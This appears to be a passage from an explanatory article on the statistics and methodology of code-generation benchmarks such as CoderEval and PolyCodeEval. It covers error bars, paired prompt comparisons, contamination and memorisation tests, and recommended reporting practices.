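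The formula also treats the tasks as independent, which is doubtful for CoderEval's Java half, where the average project supplies 23 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, for example, the variance would be 1 + 22 × 0.1 = 3.2 times as large, and the margin would grow from 5.6 points to about 10.

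### Comparing two prompts

If two prompts were run on separate sets of 230 tasks, the difference between their scores would need to be about 7.9 points (√2 × 5.6) to be significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers normally run both prompts on the same tasks, so they can compare the results task by task. This paired comparison removes most of the uncertainty about whether one prompt happened to get easier tasks.

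The table shows two invented experiments in which prompt A solves 58 tasks (25.2%) and prompt B solves 69 (30.0%).

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only with prompt A | 4 | 29 |
| Solved only with prompt B | 15 | 40 |
| Same result with both | 211 | 161 |
| P-value | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two prompts gave different results. If the prompts were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one. A split as uneven as 15 to 4 would then be rare, but one as uneven as 40 to 29 would happen almost a quarter of the time. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that prompt B is better and the second is not, even though both experiments gave the same scores.

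According to Wang, if two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Many of the differences between CoderEval prompts are small enough that pairing the results by task matters. For example, rewriting the Python docstrings raised ChatGPT's pass@1 by 5.5 points. That gain is too small to be convincing from the averages alone, but a paired comparison of the task-by-task results could show whether it was real.

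### Why gpt-3.5-turbo scored 15% on easy functions

In the original CoderEval experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo had a pass@1 of 15.36% on Python functions that need only the standard library. In CodePromptEval, three later models all scored close to 90% on nearly the same functions. Several things differed:

| | CoderEval | CodePromptEval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Small 22B |
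| Description | Original docstring | Docstring reduced to the code's purpose |
| Other information | Function name and signature | Average over 32 combinations of five elements |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attempts per prompt | 10 | 3 |
| Function name corrected before testing | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Tasks at this level | 28 | 25 |

The three excluded tasks explain very little of the gap of about 75 points. With ten attempts at each of 28 tasks, a score of 15.36% means that 43 of 280 solutions passed. Even if all 43 were for the 25 remaining tasks, the score would rise only to 17.2%. Chance can't explain such a large gap either, even with so few tasks.

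The 15.36% doesn't seem to be a misprint, because it agrees with the average that Yu and colleagues give for all standalone functions. (The same check exposes a different error. They report that ChatGPT solved 82.86% of the self-contained Python functions within ten attempts, but their totals fit only 62.86%.)

A weak model is only part of the explanation. The same gpt-3.5-turbo scored 71.60% on Java functions that need only the standard library and 52.29% on self-contained Python functions. Within ten attempts, it solved 8 of the 28 Python tasks, while the far smaller CodeGen and PanGu-Coder each solved 10. On HumanEval, however, ChatGPT's pass@5 was more than three times CodeGen's.

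This pattern suggests a problem with the prompt or the harness that mainly affected ChatGPT's Python code. For example, ChatGPT may have put import statements above the function, and the software that extracted its code may have dropped them. This would fit the higher score on self-contained functions, which need no imports, but it is only a guess. Reading the failed solutions would test it.

The CodePromptEval results show that these functions are easy for a capable model with a suitable prompt and harness. The 75-point difference can't be attributed to better models alone, because nobody has separated the effect of the model from that of the other changes. Khojah and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and released the data, but their paper reports only that the older models had lower pass rates. Sorting those results by dependency level would show how a model of the same name did on the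 same functions in the newer setup.

### Testing for contamination

Yu and colleagues said CoderEval's public code came from the previous five years, so any model trained on GitHub since then may have had the reference solutions in its training data. The mixed results with rewritten docstrings don't show whether this raised scores. Researchers have tried several more direct tests.

One way to check for memorisation is to compare models' scores on old code with their scores on code written after their training data ended. Rahman and colleagues compared 200 of RealClassEval's classes from CodeSearchNet, a dataset that developers often use to train code models, with 200 from repositories created after 31 March 2025. Six of the seven models showed no significant difference. The seventh, GPT-OSS, showed a tiny difference, apparently in favour of the newer classes, whereas memorisation would favour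 the older ones.

This test can detect a large average advantage on familiar code. Memorisation should have helped here, because the prompts left out most of the surrounding project and a model that had memorised a class would also have memorised the names it used. But Rahman and colleagues could only assume that the models had trained on CodeSearchNet, which contains individual functions, not whole classes, and they don't present the result as a direct test of memorisation. The newer classes were also longer, averaging 188 lines compared with 74, although the difference was not statistically significant. An average over 200 classes would also hide a few that a model had memorised completely.

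Another test is to look for copied text. Besides the similarity check described earlier, Khojah and colleagues compared the generated functions with the reference solutions using CrystalBLEU, a measure that ignores short sequences common to most code. Llama 3's average similarity was between 7.5% and 16.8%, depending on the prompt. Both results make widespread copying unlikely, but text comparison can miss copied logic. In the earlier ticket-price example, `return 5 if age < 12 else 10` does the same thing as the original `if` statement but shares little of its text. Very short functions can also be similar by coincidence, since there are few sensible ways to write them.

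*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Imperial College London, looks for memorised logic by comparing models trained on particular code with models not trained on it. AI agents wrote inputs to check whether each model's version of a function behaved like the original. A function counted as memorised only if the model trained on it reproduced its behaviour and the other model didn't. Across four open models, this method identified 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions as memorised in a form that text comparison had missed.

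At the same rates, this memorisation would affect between one and eight of CoderEval's 230 tasks. The true number could be higher, because CoderEval uses popular projects and the researchers found more memorisation where the training data contained several functions with the same logic. This test is the most convincing of the group because it has a control, but it requires knowing what each model was trained on, which companies rarely disclose.

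Researchers can also disguise the task. *Unseen Horizons* (2024) rewrote the descriptions, code and dependencies of functions from real projects, and the test pass rates of four models fell by 15.3% to 62.5% on average. These appear to be relative drops, so a score of 40% would fall to between 34% and 15%. In *BioCoder* (2023), a benchmark of bioinformatics code, replacing function and parameter names with labels such as `FUNCTION` and `VAR0` also lowered ChatGPT's performance. The researchers thought the drop was too small for memorisation alone to explain ChatGPT's results.

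Disguising a function removes useful information as well as cues that could help a model recall it. If the signature of `hydrate_time` became `FUNCTION(VAR0, VAR1=None)`, it would no longer show that the second input was a time zone. Even a model that had never seen the project would be expected to score lower. A better experiment would disguise both old functions and functions written after the training data ended. If scores fell by 12 points on the old functions and 9 on the new ones, only the extra 3 points would suggest memorisation.

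*When Names Disappear* (2025) avoids some of this problem by asking models to predict what a piece of code will output. Changing the names in code doesn't affect how it runs, yet it lowered accuracy by more than ten points for nearly every model. In a further test, the researchers changed the inputs and counted how often a model still gave the answer from the original dataset. Models sometimes did, but much less often after renaming, when the rate often fell to zero. Repeating the original answer after the inputs have changed is fairly direct evidence of memorisation, but predicting an output is a different task from writing a function.

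Together, these tests suggest that memorisation somewhat raises scores on real code but doesn't explain most of the successes. This conclusion is weakest for the newest models, since no test included a model released in late 2026.

### Functions, files and whole repositories

PolyCodeEval (Yang et al., October 2026) has tasks of three sizes, built from the same 58 repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++. The model writes a function, a file or an entire repository. For a repository, it starts from either a written specification or a skeleton with the files and interfaces in place.

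| Task | Number of tasks | Average length | GPT-5.4 without tools | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 2,324 | 29 lines | 48.8% | 71.7% (GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder) |
| File | 150 | 898 lines | 55.3% | 76.7% (GPT-5.4 in Codex) |
| Repository, with skeleton | 58 | 2,464 lines | not tested | 31.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) |
| Repository, from specification | 58 | 2,464 lines | not tested | 22.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) |

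RepoCoder searches the project, drafts the function and uses the draft to search again. Claude Code and Codex (here OpenAI's coding agent, not its 2021 model) can read and edit a project's files. Each score is the share of tasks where the code built and passed every test.

GPT-5.4 surprisingly did better on files than on functions, even though a file counts as solved only if everything in it works. The two sets contain different mixes of code, so Yang and colleagues also compared the same 1,891 functions in both conditions. They took each function out of the file the model had written and tested it by itself. GPT-5.4's score rose from 50.1% when it wrote only the function to 55.0% when it wrote the whole file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. Both gains were significant in paired tests. A request for a whole file includes descriptions of the neighbouring functions, which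 probably helps the model use the right interfaces.

The file scores also show that most failures are concentrated in certain files. The 1,891 functions come from at most 150 files, an average of at least 12 per file. If each function failed independently half the time, a file with 12 functions would pass about once in 4,000 attempts, but over half the files passed. As with CoderEval's Java projects, the 2,324 functions therefore provide less information than the same number of independent functions would, and the usual margin of error, about two points, is too narrow.

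The best results for functions (71.7%) and files (76.7%) come from different tools, so they don't show which task is easier. Whole repositories are clearly much harder, but 58 tasks are too few to distinguish similar systems. With the skeleton, for example, Claude Code completed 18 repositories and Codex 17.

The averages for functions also hide large differences between languages. Compared with no retrieval, RepoCoder raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.3% to 65.4% in Java but barely changed it in Python, where it went from 42.5% to 42.1%. Python accounts for only 252 of the 2,324 functions, while C++ accounts for 836, so the overall gain is a poor measure of the effect in Python.

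GPT-5.4's functions passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but this figure leaves out the 36.5% of functions that didn't build. If those counted as zero, the average would be about 58%. RealClassEval's scores are also average shares of tests passed, so neither benchmark's figure is comparable with a pass@1 score.

Claude Code also produced no output that the harness could test for 20 of the 150 files, in some cases because it exceeded a ten-minute limit. Yang and colleagues counted these as failures, which gave it a score of 56.7%. Excluding them would raise the score to 65.4%. The lower score is better for judging how often the tool works within that limit, while the higher one is closer to the quality of the code it finished.

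### Which models the scores describe

There appear to be no published scores for the frontier models of late 2026 on CoderEval, DevEval or PolyCodeEval. The newest are for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro on PolyCodeEval, and for GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-v3.2 on CoderEval. Models have improved quickly at programming, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do, especially when those models can search the project themselves.

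HumanEval could not fill this gap because it can no longer rank the best models. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested three older models on the Python problems of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version. GPT-4o scored 95.12%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 94.51% and Grok 3 93.29%, a spread of three problems. On the same problems in Rust, Grok 3 came first with 83.54% and GPT-4o last with 69.51%, so the order in one language doesn't predict the order in another.

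### What benchmark papers leave out

Many benchmark papers omit the information that readers would need to make such comparisons. Cao and colleagues found the following in their survey of 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Considered contamination | 20.2% |
| Repeated the evaluation | 33.4% |
| Gave settings such as temperature | 50.5% |
| Published the prompts | 61.8% |
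| Described the experiment's environment | 6.3% |
| Published logs of the results | 16.7% |

The survey records only what papers and their public materials mention, so some teams may have taken precautions without reporting them. The shares also depend partly on whether the denominator is all 672 benchmarks or only the 585 with results for language models. Missing documentation still makes the work harder to repeat.

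Some of the omissions are deliberate. Cao and colleagues also questioned 49 researchers, about half of whom had built code benchmarks. All of them thought a checklist would improve quality, but over 40% considered it unimportant to record and publish the hardware and software used. One of the two audits of CoderEval's Python tasks found nine failing reference solutions and the other found 39, which is a good argument for publishing these details.

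### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the pass or fail result of every attempt at every task. Other researchers can then recalculate the score for a different set of tasks, run a paired comparison and check whether one project dominates the result. They also need to know how the researchers produced those results:

- Identify the benchmark version and list the excluded tasks, with the reason for each. State whether timeouts and unusable answers count as failures.
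- Print at least one complete prompt, exactly as the model received it, and release the rest. This settles whether the model saw the original docstring, the signature, examples or project code.
- Give the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature, the length limit and any tools the model could use.
- Describe everything the harness does to an answer before testing it, such as extracting the code, renaming the function or correcting the indentation.
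- Release the environment as a fixed image, and report how many reference solutions passed in it at the time of the experiment.
- Define the metric, give the number of attempts per task, and include a margin of error that allows for tasks from the same project.
- Compare the dates of the source code with the end of the model's training data, if the developer has disclosed it.
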